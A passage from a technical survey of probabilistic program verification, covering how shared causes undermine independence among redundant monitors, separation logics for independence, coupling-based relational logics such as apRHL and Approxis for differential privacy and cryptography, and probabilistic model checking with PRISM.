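Multiplying all three probabilities doesn't strictly require independence. It is enough that a monitor's bound of 0.01 still holds on the runs where the monitors before it have already missed. This is a state-wise guarantee in which the state records the earlier misses. (Xie's product-like rule for sequences needs no independence either, but it bounds the probability that at least one step fails.)

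### Shared causes

Now suppose that 5% of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a power dip that blinds all three. The shared cause then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The other misses are independent and have a probability of about 0.0095 per monitor. All three monitors miss with probability

0.0005 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0005009,

about 500 times the figure for independent monitors. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of it.

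| Harm occurs if | No assumption | Independent misses | Shared cause behind 5% of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one monitor misses | 0.03 | 0.0297 | 0.0287 |
| at least two miss | 0.015 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| all three miss | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

A fourth monitor would reduce one in a million to one in a hundred million if the misses were independent, but it would barely change the 0.0005. The difference grows with more backups. If ten components each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but about 10⁻⁴ if a shared cause accounts for just 1% of the failures. Nuclear engineers have long studied such common cause failures (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses a deficiency at a plant, it often finds that an increased potential for common cause failure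 contributes substantially to the risk.

A shared condition can also make misses more likely without making them certain. Suppose the rover gets a second camera and hits an obstacle only if both cameras miss it or the brakes fail. Each camera misses 0.1% of obstacles on average, but the rate is 5% in fog, which covers 1% of junctions, and about 0.05% elsewhere. Even if the misses are independent in any given weather, both cameras miss with probability

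0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025,

25 times the product of the two averages. The product, 0.000001, is a valid bound if each camera's bound of 0.001 holds in every kind of weather and the misses are independent once the weather is fixed. In that case the collision bound for the whole route falls from 0.022 to

100 × 0.2 × (0.000001 + 0.0001) = 0.00202,

nearly all of it from the brakes.

### Counting failures among many components

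Some systems tolerate some failures. Suppose a data store uses 1,000 disks, each of which fails within a year with probability 0.01, and loses data only if more than 30 fail. Adding the failure probabilities gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability but is also the average number of failures. The argument used for the majority vote therefore applies here too. Its general form is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average μ is at least a with probability at most μ/a, for any a > 0. So more than 30 disks fail with probability at most 10/31, or about 0.32. Without independence this is the best possible bound, because 31 randomly chosen disks might fail together with probability 10/31 and none otherwise.

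Independent disks would have to fail in such numbers by coincidence. Chernoff's bound makes use of this by applying Markov's inequality to a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of failures, N. Take 3.1 to the power N. Each disk multiplies this quantity by 3.1 if it fails and by 1 if it doesn't, so on average by 0.01 × 3.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.021. For independent disks, the average of the product is the product of the averages, 1.021¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than e²¹. If more than 30 disks fail, the quantity is at least 3.1³¹. Markov's inequality then gives

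Pr[N > 30] ≤ e²¹ / 3.1³¹ ≈ 0.0000008,

or about 8 in ten million. (The exact probability is about 6 in a hundred million.) Any base above 1 gives a valid bound, and 31/10 gives the smallest one of this form.

Such results are called concentration bounds because they show that a sum usually stays close to its average. They are as sensitive to shared causes as the product is. If 5% of disk failures came from an event, such as a fire, that destroys all 1,000 disks, the probability of losing data would be at least 0.0005, about 650 times Chernoff's bound.

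### Proving independence from the program text

Independence inside a program usually comes from separate random draws, so a logic can derive it from the program's text. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (Barthe, Hsu and Liao, 2020) does this with the separating conjunction *, which Eris uses for memory and credits. In this logic, PSL, conditions describe the whole distribution over states. U[x] means that all possible values of x are equally likely. "U[x] and U[y]" allows x and y to be related, or even always equal. U[x] * U[y] adds that they are independent. More generally, P * Q is true if P and Q hold for two disjoint sets of variables and the probability of any combination of values is the product of the probabilities for the two sets.

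Here is a proof that two random bits are independent, with the conditions in braces:

```
{true}
x := random bit
{U[x]}
y := random bit
{U[x] * U[y]}
```

The sampling rule gives U[x] after the first line and U[y] after the second line taken alone. The second line neither changes x nor reads anything that depends on x, so the frame rule can carry U[x] across that line and join it to U[y] with *.

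A shared variable blocks this proof. Li, Ahmed and Holtzen (2023), in *Lilac*, discuss the following program, which also describes two monitors with a shared cause:

```
z := random bit      (shared cause)
x := random bit      (fault in monitor A only)
y := random bit      (fault in monitor B only)
a := x or z          (monitor A misses)
b := y or z          (monitor B misses)
```

After the three draws, x, y and z are independent. The line for `a` reads x and z, so the frame rule can carry y across it. The line for `b` reads y and z. To carry `a` across that line, the verifier would need `a` to be independent of z, but the program has just computed `a` from z. No other proof of independence can succeed, because the two misses are dependent. Each has probability 3/4, and they occur together with probability 5/8, not the 9/16 that independence would give.

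Lilac can prove the weaker but still useful result that the misses are conditionally independent given z. Its conditioning operator lets the verifier fix the value of z and reason about each case separately. If z is true, `a` and `b` are both true, and constants are independent of everything. If z is false, `a` equals x and `b` equals y, which are independent. Conditional independence justified treating the shared cause and the independent misses separately in the calculation for three monitors.

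In Lilac, the two sides of * are probability spaces, which are collections of events with their probabilities. They are separate if Pr[E and F] = Pr[E] × Pr[F] for every event E on one side and F on the other. This definition covers every case of independence, including between continuous variables. Li, Ahmed and Holtzen use Lilac to verify an intricate weighted sampling algorithm. Lilac doesn't cover programs that overwrite their variables. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) applies Lilac to the protection of secrets against attackers who can observe some of a device's internal values.

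Computing one variable from another doesn't always make them dependent. The one-time pad encrypts a message bit m with a random key bit k as c = m xor k, which is 1 if exactly one of m and k is 1. Here c is independent of m, so someone who sees only c learns nothing about the message. The frame rule cannot prove this independence, but PSL has an axiom about xor that does.

Selecting runs can also create dependence. If we toss two fair coins and keep only the runs with at least one head, then whenever one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Similarly, an incident log that records only runs in which at least one monitor missed would make independent monitors look dependent. PSL therefore requires the test in a random conditional to be independent of the condition that both branches rely on. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (Ho, Wu and Raad, 2025) gives rules for programs that discard runs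 that don't match an observation.

*Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule* (Jereb and Simpson, 2025) notes that PSL also requires a fixed limit on the number of loop iterations and doesn't allow loop tests to depend on random values. Jereb and Simpson prove a simpler frame rule for a language without these restrictions. In this setting, separate parts may share a variable only if its value isn't random. They have not yet developed a full set of proof rules around the frame rule.

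### Dependence that does no harm

If one failure makes the others less likely, the product of the probabilities is still a safe upper bound for all of them failing. Bao, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021), in *A Separation Logic for Negative Dependence*, extend PSL to such cases. Their logic, LINA, keeps * for independence and adds a weaker conjunction for negative association. Roughly, two groups of variables are separate in this weaker sense if

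average of (f × g) ≤ (average of f) × (average of g)

whenever f depends on one group, g depends on the other, and both functions rise, or both fall, with their inputs. Independent variables satisfy this with equality. Chernoff's bound also holds for negatively associated variables.

Their main example is the Bloom filter, which records a set compactly as an array of bits that all start at 0. Adding an item sets a few bits to 1, at positions given by hash functions, and a query returns "present" if all the bits for that item are 1. This answer is wrong if the item was never added and other items set all of those bits. In his original 1970 analysis, Bloom assumed that the bits are independent, and many papers repeated the analysis. In 2008, Bose and colleagues showed that the supposed upper bound on the error rate was a lower bound.

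LINA's proof starts from a single hash, which sets exactly one position and so makes every other position less likely to be set. It then shows that each later step preserves negative association. By Chernoff's bound, the fraction of set bits is at most its average μ plus a margin t, except with probability δ. With H hash functions, a union bound then gives an error rate of at most (μ + t)ᴴ + δ. For 10,000 bits, 1,000 items, seven hash functions and δ = 0.000001, the bound is about 0.012.

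The form of Chernoff's bound in LINA uses the number of variables but not their average, so it is weak for rare failures. For the 1,000 disks it gives about 0.83, which is worse than the 0.32 from Markov's inequality.

### Comparing programs and allocating memory

*Bluebell* (Bao, D'Osualdo and Farzan, 2024) combines independence with proofs that compare several programs. In this logic, P * Q means that each program's distribution splits into two independent parts, one for P and one for Q. In one example, two programs use sampling to test whether a number lies between the smallest and largest members of a set. One program draws N members to check the upper limit and another N to check the lower limit. The other draws 2N members and uses all of them for both checks. Its two checks are dependent because they share samples, so the probability that both succeed can't be found by multiplying their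 separate probabilities.

The proof uses a coupling, which pairs each draw of one program with a draw of the other and treats the two as equal. Whenever the program with separate samples finds a member beyond a limit, the program that reuses its samples finds it too. The program that reuses its samples is therefore at least as likely to answer "yes" correctly, and the proof doesn't have to calculate either program's success probability.

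None of these logics can handle programs that allocate memory as they run, because the address a program receives may depend on earlier random draws. *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (Lohse, Rohde et al., 2026) gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether a program uses up one address before it stores two further coin tosses. The stored tosses end up at addresses 0 and 1 in some runs and at 1 and 2 in others. PSL would require the two tosses to have sets of addresses that never overlap across all runs, but address 1 holds the first stored toss in some runs and the second in others. The paper's logic, Amaryllis, requires separate parts to be independent and to use different addresses only within each random outcome, so it can prove that the two stored tosses are independent.

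The long-term aim is to support independence alongside the features of logics like Eris, which is built on Iris. So far, Amaryllis covers only sequential programs that always terminate and draw from finitely many values. Its proofs are machine-checked in Rocq. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) expresses independence in a different mathematical setting, and nobody yet knows how to unify the two approaches. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) explains why the frame rule needs more care when programs contain nondeterministic choices.

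### Independence as an empirical premise

All these logics assume that every random draw in a program is independent of what came before. If a verifier models two cameras as two separate draws, their misses will be provably independent in the logic, whether or not the real cameras' misses are. The independence of physical components is therefore a premise that needs evidence from outside the proof.

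Engineers generally accept that hardware failures caused by wear are independent, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, but independence is less obvious for design faults in software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts that each version went through a million tests and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this program at the 99% confidence level.

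Language models have made it much cheaper to write additional versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same specification. But models trained on the same data may misread a specification in the same way, and neural networks used as monitors may miss the same unusual cases. Using different models might reduce these shared errors, but only tests can show by how much.

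A tester needs about three million independent cases without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that three monitors all miss the same case less than once in a million cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

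A smaller test can still be worthwhile. In 100,000 cases, a shared cause behind 5% of misses would produce about 50 joint misses, while independent monitors would produce 0.1 on average. If the tester finds none, the joint miss probability is below 0.00003 with 95% confidence, provided the test cases are representative of real use. This bound doesn't depend on the monitors being independent. It is 30 times the one in a million that independence would give, but over 300 times lower than the 0.01 bound that requires no assumptions.

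## Carrying a bound from an ideal system to the real one

A system that is hard to analyse may differ only slightly from a much simpler one. For example, a rover with good brakes behaves almost like a rover whose brakes never fail. The verifier can prove a failure bound for the simpler system, called the ideal system, and separately bound how much more often the real one can fail. This is called relational verification because it needs a proof about two programs at once.

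With perfect brakes, the rover crashes only when the camera misses an obstacle. The probability of that on the whole route is at most 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02. We still need to bound how much the real brakes can add to this probability.

### Couplings

A coupling is a way of running two random processes together so that a verifier can compare their outcomes pair by pair. Formally, it is a distribution over pairs of outcomes in which the first outcome, taken alone, follows the distribution of one process and the second follows that of the other. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of two fair coins. Each coin on its own stays fair whether the coupling makes them always land the same way or always land opposite ways.

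The verifier can choose whichever coupling is most convenient because, as Hsu explains, the truth of a comparison between two output distributions doesn't depend on whether the programs share their random numbers. The coupling exists only in the proof, so the real and ideal rovers never have to be run together.

Suppose a coupling makes the two systems end in the same state except with probability δ. Whenever the real system fails, either the ideal system fails too or the two have ended in different states. By the union bound,

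Pr[real fails] ≤ Pr[ideal fails] + δ.

A good coupling keeps δ small. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 disagree half the time if the verifier tosses them independently. The verifier can instead use one uniform random number between 0 and 1 to decide both tosses, so that the fair coin lands heads if the number is below 0.50 and the other coin lands heads if it is below 0.51. The coins then disagree only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has probability 0.01.

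### Approximate liftings and apRHL

Adding δ gives a loose bound when the ideal system's failures are very rare. Suppose a program adds whole-number Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 to a count that is 20 in the ideal system and 21 in the real one. Under even the best coupling, the two results differ with probability about 0.05, so an ideal failure bound of one in a billion becomes a real bound of about 0.05. But no result is more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely in one system as in the other, so the real failure probability is at most about 1.105 in a billion.

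Differential privacy, the standard definition of privacy for statistics about people, combines both measures. If two databases differ in one person's record, the probability of any event may be at most e^ε times as high on one database as on the other, plus δ. Barthe, Köpf and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, introduced approximate probabilistic relational Hoare logic (apRHL) in 2012 to prove such statements. Its judgments have the form

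⊢ S ~⟨ε, δ⟩ S′ : P ⟹ Q.

Here P and Q are conditions on a pair of states, one from each program. For example, Q might be the condition that x differs by at most 1 between the two runs. In privacy proofs, S and S′ are the same program run on two databases, but they can also be a real system and an ideal one.

The judgment is true if, from every pair of starting states that satisfies P, the two output distributions are related by an approximate lifting of Q. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2016), in *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy*, define this through two distributions over pairs, L and R, instead of the single one in a coupling:

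- The left-hand members of L follow the real system's distribution, and the right-hand members of R follow the ideal system's.
- Every pair that has positive probability in L or R satisfies Q.
- For every set A of pairs, L(A) ≤ e^ε × R(A) + δ.

If L and R are the same, they form an ordinary coupling. Letting them differ allows for the factor e^ε. For example, suppose a valve sticks with probability 0.0002 in the real system and 0.0001 in the ideal one. L assigns probability 0.0002 to the pair (stuck, stuck), R assigns it 0.0001, and both assign the remaining probability to (free, free). The valves agree in both pairs, and L is never more than twice R. So equality holds with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0, whereas in any ordinary coupling the valves disagree with probability at least 0.0001.

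To derive the inequality that transfers a failure bound, let Q be "if the real system has failed, so has the ideal one".

- The probability that the real system fails is the probability under L that the left-hand member has failed.
- This is at most e^ε times the same probability under R, plus δ.
- Under R, the right-hand member has failed whenever the left-hand one has, and it fails exactly as often as the ideal system.

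Therefore

Pr[real fails] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ideal fails] + δ.

If the ideal system never fails, the real system fails with probability at most δ, however large ε is. The inequality only bounds the real system's failures by the ideal system's, so the reverse bound requires a second judgment with the programs swapped.

The rules resemble those of aHL. If S₁ and S₁′ lead from P to Q′ with (ε₁, δ₁), and S₂ and S₂′ lead from Q′ to Q with (ε₂, δ₂), the sequences lead from P to Q with

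(ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂).

The guarantee for the later pair must be state-wise, which here means that it holds from every pair of states satisfying Q′. In a conditional, both programs must take the same branch, and both branches need the same ε and δ. In a loop, both programs must stop after the same iteration, and the total ε and δ are the sums over all iterations.

For the rover, the real and ideal brakes differ with probability 0.0001 when there is an obstacle and not at all when the junction is clear. The conditional rule uses 0.0001 for both cases, so the brakes add 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the bound, bringing the total to 0.03. The factor of 0.2 remains only in the camera's part of the bound, because the verifier proved that part separately with the expectation calculus.

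### Distances that build up over many steps

If ε = 0, Q is equality, and both programs always terminate, δ bounds the total variation distance between their output distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. A standard result in probability theory guarantees a "maximal coupling", in which the two outcomes differ with probability exactly equal to this distance. For the two coins, the maximal coupling is the one that uses the shared random number.

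Maximal couplings give a bound for processes that run for T steps. Suppose two processes start in the same state, and from every state the distributions of their next steps are at most δ apart. As long as the processes are in the same state, the verifier uses a maximal coupling for the next step, so they stay together with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever has happened earlier. After they separate, the verifier can let them run independently. They stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, which gives

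distance after T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ Tδ.

The final inequality is the union bound over the step at which the ideal and real runs separate. The result covers the run's whole history, not just its last state, so it also applies to a failure that can happen at any step. It still applies when the ideal system is a learned model of the environment.

Treating a whole junction as one step restores the factor of 0.2 that the conditional rule lost. From every state, the real and ideal rovers' next junctions are at most 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 apart. Over 100 junctions the distance is at most 0.002, so the collision bound is 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.022, the same as in the expectation calculus.

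As with Xie's sharper rule for sequences, the power improves on the sum only when the total is large. For 100 steps with δ = 0.01, the power gives 0.63 and the sum gives 1. The power is exact if the real system permanently leaves the ideal behaviour with probability δ at each step. But it can be far too high for a system whose state depends little on its past. For example, if every step draws a completely new state, the final states are only δ apart after any number of steps.

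Suppose the next steps are at most δ apart on average over the states the ideal system visits, but not necessarily in every state. The sum Tδ still holds because, as with the imitation learner, both processes visit the same states until they separate. The power (1 − δ)^T may not hold, because it requires the chance of staying together to be at least 1 − δ after every history.

### Where a plain sum of ε is far too high

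apRHL's ordinary rules add the ε values of successive steps, so multiplicative differences build up quickly. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 each, the sum is 10, and the ideal failure bound grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An ideal bound of one in a million becomes a bound of about 0.022 for the real system.

This sum uses the worst case for every step. For any run, we can divide its probability in the real system by its probability in the ideal one. Each step multiplies this ratio by a factor between e^−0.1 and e^0.1. The ratio reaches e^10 only if every step contributes its maximum. In most runs, some steps raise it and others lower it.

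The advanced composition theorem uses this fact. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum of n terms, each between −ε and ε. In runs of the real system, each term is at most ε(e^ε − 1) on average, about 0.0105 for ε = 0.1. A concentration bound then limits how far the sum can rise above its average, except with a small probability ω that the verifier chooses. Adding ω to δ covers those exceptional runs. The totals for n steps are

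ε* = ε√(2n ln(1/ω)) + nε(e^ε − 1) and δ* = nδ + ω.

For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and ω = 10⁻⁶, ε* is 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. The multiplier falls from about 22,000 to 550, so an ideal bound of one in a million becomes about 0.00055 instead of 0.022.

| Steps | ε per step | Plain sum | Its multiplier | Advanced composition | Its multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
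| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 | 6.31 | 549 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 22,026 | 1.76 | 5.8 |

The gain is largest for many small differences. With ε = 0.1 and the same ω, advanced composition beats the sum only from 35 steps onwards. It never does when ε is at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the term nε(e^ε − 1) is then already as large as the sum. Because ω is added to the failure bound, an ω of one in a million would dominate an ideal bound of one in a trillion. Lowering ω to one in a trillion raises ε* to about 8.5, which is still below 10.

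Barthe and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for loops, which works for any relation between the two runs and not just equality. Each iteration has to meet several conditions:

- The same ε and δ hold from every pair of states that satisfies the loop's invariant.
- The iteration restores the invariant, and both runs then agree on whether to continue.
- The loop has at most n iterations.
- The two programs are close in both directions, so that neither makes any event much more likely than the other does.

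The rule as they print it requires closeness in only one direction, but the proof relies on the theorem for differential privacy, which requires it in both. Suppose the ideal process stops at each step with probability 1 − e^−0.1, about 0.095, while the real process never stops. No event is more than e^0.1 times as likely in a real step as in an ideal one, but the reverse is false because the real process cannot stop. The real process completes 100 steps with probability 1 and the ideal one with probability e^−10, about 0.000045. Multiplying 0.000045 by the plain sum's multiplier gives a bound of 1, which is correct, but a multiplier of 550 would give 0.025, which is too low. Hsu introduces symmetric judgments, which cover both directions, alongside the rule.

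Sharper versions of the theorem exist, including one for steps with different values of ε. Barthe and colleagues expect that the same method can add these to the logic with little effort.

### Reasoning up to a bad event

Cryptographers often compare two systems that behave identically unless an unlikely "bad event" happens, such as a random number occurring twice. To reason "up to bad", they show that the systems' outputs agree whenever the bad event does not happen, then bound the probability of the bad event.

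Barthe and colleagues add this pattern to apRHL and use aHL to bound the probability of the bad event. Suppose the outputs agree up to the bad event with parameters (ε, δ), and a proof in aHL shows that the event has probability at most δ′ in the real system. The outputs then agree without exception with parameters (ε, δ + δ′). The verifier can instead bound the event's probability in the ideal system, if that is easier, but then has to add e^ε × δ′ rather than δ′.

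Their example is a privacy method called propose-test-release. A hospital wants to publish its most common disease without adding noise to the answer. The program computes how many records would have to change to alter the answer, and adds Laplace noise to that number. If the noisy number is above ln(1/δ)/ε + 1, the program publishes the true answer. Otherwise it publishes nothing. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14.8.

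The bad event is that the noise raises the number by 13.8 or more, which happens with probability below one in a million. If this doesn't happen, a result above 14.8 means that the true number is more than 1, so no single patient's record can change the answer. Publishing the exact answer then reveals nothing about any one patient, and the whole program has privacy parameters (ε, δ). The proof is about two runs of the program, and part of it uses aHL to apply the union bound.

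### Approxis and the switching lemma

In apRHL, ε and δ belong to the judgment, which causes the same difficulties with modules that β causes in aHL. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* replaces δ with error credits in a logic called Approxis, which has no counterpart to the multiplicative ε. The verifier spends credits to rule out random draws on which the two programs would disagree. For example, if one program draws a number from 0 to 9 and the other from 0 to 10, the verifier can spend 1/11 of a credit to rule out the 10 and then treat the two draws as equal.

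The paper's main case study is a classic result about block ciphers, the PRP/PRF switching lemma. A block cipher encrypts blocks of fixed size, and under any one key, two different blocks never have the same encryption, since otherwise nobody could decrypt them. Its ideal version is therefore a random permutation, which never gives the same output for two inputs. A random function chooses every output independently and may repeat one, which often makes it easier to analyse. The lemma bounds the error from replacing one with the other. If there are N possible blocks and an adversary makes at most Q queries, the probability that it answers "permutation" differs between the two cases by at most

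Q(Q − 1)/(2N).

The proof couples the outputs query by query. After i different queries, the permutation has at least N − i unused outputs to choose from, while the function chooses from all N and so repeats an earlier output with probability at most i/N. The verifier spends i/N credits to rule out a repeat and can then assume that both give the same new output. Adding i/N for i from 0 to Q − 1 gives the bound, the same sum as for collisions in the hash function.

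The adversary's code is unknown, so the verifier cannot step through it. Approxis only needs the adversary to be a well-typed program that can use the function solely by calling it, and the function to have a wrapper that counts calls and stops answering after Q. It is then enough to prove that the two wrapped functions agree on each call. The proof keeps the unspent credits, the call counter and the table of earlier outputs in an invariant that holds between calls. A second proof with the programs swapped bounds the difference in the other direction. The Coq proof assistant has checked the whole argument, which is useful because several published proofs of the lemma are faulty.

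With 64-bit blocks, N is 2⁶⁴. The bound is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for a million queries, but 0.5 for 2³² queries (about four billion). With 128-bit blocks, the bound for 2³² queries is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

Cryptographers can chain such comparisons by adding the distances. The same paper shows that an adversary can tell the ciphertexts of an encryption scheme built on a random function from random numbers with an advantage of at most Q²/(2N). Using a random permutation instead adds at most Q(Q − 1)/(2N), by the switching lemma, so the total bound is just under Q²/N.

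Approxis can also average credits over random outcomes, as Eris does, so the rover's brakes again cost only 0.00002 per junction.

The distance between the ideal system and the real one can be zero. For example, a program can simulate a die by tossing three coins, reading the result as a number from 0 to 7, and starting again after a 6 or 7. No fixed number of tosses is always enough, but a restart has probability 1/4, so error amplification, the method used for the docking loop, can quadruple any positive credit at each restart until it reaches 1. This proves that the simulated die has the same distribution as a fair one, so a failure bound proved with a fair die holds unchanged for the simulated one.

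### Later logics for differential privacy

In *Beyond Differential Privacy*, Barthe and Olmedo extend the relational logic for privacy to a family of distances between distributions. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) translates the program into one without randomness that simulates the two runs being compared, so ordinary Hoare logic can replace the relational logic.

*Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)* (Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) restores the multiplicative parameter that Approxis leaves out. Its logic, Clutch-DP, has multiplicative credits for ε and additive credits for δ. The verifier can split either kind and get the same sums as in apRHL's sequence rule.

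Clutch-DP can also return multiplicative credits, which lets some programs cost far less than the sum over their steps. In the Above Threshold algorithm, the program adds noise to a threshold and then to the answer of each query, and stops at the first noisy answer that reaches the noisy threshold. Changing one person's record changes any query's true answer by at most 1. Half of the total ε pays for a coupling in which the noisy thresholds of the two runs differ by exactly 1. The other half pays for the next comparison, which has two possible outcomes in the proof:

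- Both noisy answers reach their thresholds. The credits are gone, but the algorithm stops.
- Both stay below. The verifier gets the credits back and can use them for the next query.

If 999 queries stay below the threshold and the 1,000th reaches it, the total privacy budget used is ε. Deducting ε/2 for every comparison would use about 500ε. Restoring the ε/2 after each below-threshold result is sound because the two outcomes exclude each other, but Haselwarter and colleagues needed a new composition theorem to justify it. Such proofs are easy to get wrong, and several published privacy proofs for Sparse Vector, which runs Above Threshold repeatedly, were wrong.

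The logic covers programs that track their own privacy budget as they run. Privacy libraries often include a filter that stores the remaining ε and runs a requested computation only if enough is left. The analyst can then choose how much ε to use on each question after seeing earlier answers, and the total cannot exceed the original budget as long as the ε declared for each computation is correct. Haselwarter and colleagues verify such a filter, as well as a cache that answers a repeated question with the stored noisy answer and so uses no more ε. They checked the proofs in Rocq.

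## Computing totals with probabilistic model checking

All the logics described so far require a person or a search procedure to find part of the proof, such as a loop invariant, a distribution of credits or a coupling. A probabilistic model checker needs none of these. It takes a model with finitely many states and a probability for every transition, and computes the probability of reaching a bad state. PRISM, from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, and Storm, from RWTH Aachen University, are widely used open-source model checkers. But a model checker needs the probability of every possible next step from each of a component's states, whereas aHL can work with only an upper limit on the component's probability of failure.

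### Equations for reaching a bad state

A Markov chain consists of states and, for every two states s and t, the probability P(s, t) of moving from s to t in one step. Let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in s ever reaches a bad state. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is bad.
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state.
- x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) × x(t) for every other state.

The tool finds the states with value 0 by searching the transition graph. This leaves a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. Without the search, a harmless state that only returns to itself would allow many solutions, as the endless loop does in the expectation calculus.

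In a Markov decision process, a state may also offer a choice between several actions. The choice can stand for a controller's decision, for the order in which parallel components take their steps, or for anything else to which the verifier cannot assign a probability. A strategy is a rule that settles every choice, possibly at random and possibly depending on the history of the run. A run has a definite probability of failure only under a particular strategy, so a failure bound has to hold for all of them. The highest failure probabilities are the smallest solution of

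x(s) = the maximum, over all actions a available in s, of Σₜ P(s, a, t) × x(t),

with x(s) = 1 for bad states as before.

The docking loop is a small example with three states: trying, docked and damaged. Each normal attempt damages the rover with probability 0.01 and leaves it still trying with probability 0.29. Suppose the rover can also approach slowly, which damages it with probability 0.005 and leaves it still trying with probability 0.695. Write x for the value of "trying". The value of "damaged" is 1 and that of "docked" is 0, so

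x = the larger of 0.01 + 0.29x and 0.005 + 0.695x.

A rover that always makes normal attempts ends up damaged with probability about 0.0141, as before. For one that always approaches slowly, the probability is 0.005/0.305, or about 0.0164, because the slow approach halves the risk of each attempt but needs more than twice as many attempts. Substituting 0.0164 for x in both expressions gives 0.0148 and 0.0164. The larger equals x, as the equation requires, so no mixture of the two approaches has a higher probability of damage.

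A tool can solve such equations by linear programming, which finds the smallest x that is at least as large as each expression. Park induction uses the same condition, with one inequality for each action. Alternatively, a tool can use value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly from 0, as in the expectation calculus, and so gives a slightly low figure if it stops early. Most tools use value iteration because it works on much larger systems, according to Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker.

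### The rover as a Markov chain

In PRISM's language, the rover's route takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module rover
  left    : [0..100] init 100;
  crashed : bool init false;
  [] left>0 & !crashed -> 0.00021998 : (crashed'=true)
                        + 0.99978002 : (left'=left-1);
  [] left=0 | crashed  -> true;
endmodule
```

The variable `left` counts the remaining junctions. The number 0.00021998 is the probability of a collision at one junction, 0.2 × 0.0010999, as in the expectation calculus. The query `P=? [ F crashed ]` asks for the probability that `crashed` is ever true. With n junctions left, the equation is

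x(n) = 0.00021998 + 0.99978002 × x(n − 1), with x(0) = 0,

and its solution for 100 junctions is 1 − 0.99978002¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0218, against 0.022 from the expectation calculus and 0.11 from the plain sum.

This model treats the suppliers' upper limits as exact failure probabilities. That is safe for the rover because extra failures can only raise the result, but in other systems it could give a total that is too low. For example, if a fault in the speed controller made the rover stop safely, more frequent faults would mean that the rover reached fewer junctions. Setting the controller's failure probability to its upper limit would then give the fewest collisions, so the verifier would need a model that allows a range of probabilities.

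### How the number of states grows

The rover's model has 201 reachable states. A model of two independent rovers needs a state for every combination, or 201² = 40,401 states. A model of five needs about 330 billion, and storing one probability for each state takes 2.6 terabytes at eight bytes per number. Adding memory helps little, because each additional two-state component can double the size of the model. A thousand times as much memory makes room for only about ten more such components.

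Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013) show how quickly this happens in a real algorithm in *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking*. In the randomized consensus algorithm of Aspnes and Herlihy, several processes try to agree on a value over a number of rounds, using a shared random coin in each. The model of two processes and three rounds has 5,158 states. Adding a third process raises this to 1.4 million, and adding a fourth round raises it to 150 million. PRISM solved the largest of these models in under six hours on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, but ran out of memory on a version with just over a billion states. It could construct that model because it stores repeated structure only once, but the probabilities have less repeated structure.

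Those sizes are from 2013, and bigger machines can now handle larger models. But at eight bytes per state, a billion states still take 8 gigabytes, before counting the transitions. How far a tool can go beyond that depends on how regular the model is, so the limit isn't a single number of states.

### Assumptions that hold with a stated probability

A verifier can avoid building the combined model by checking the components one at a time. Assume-guarantee rules for systems without probability are decades old. One component guarantees a property A, and another guarantees the goal G provided that A holds. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended this to cases where A holds only with some probability. For two components M₁ and M₂, their rule has two premises:

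- M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p_A.
- Whenever M₂ is part of a system that satisfies A with probability at least p_A, that system satisfies G with probability at least p_G.

The conclusion is that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least p_G. A and G are safety properties, meaning any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A small automaton can therefore follow the run and enter an error state as soon as one occurs.

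In their example, a sensor that detects a problem should tell a device to power down by sending "warn" and then "shutdown", but it leaves out "warn" with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly if it receives the warning, but only 90% of the time if it doesn't. The goal G is that the device never fails to power down correctly, and the assumption A is that "warn" comes before "shutdown".

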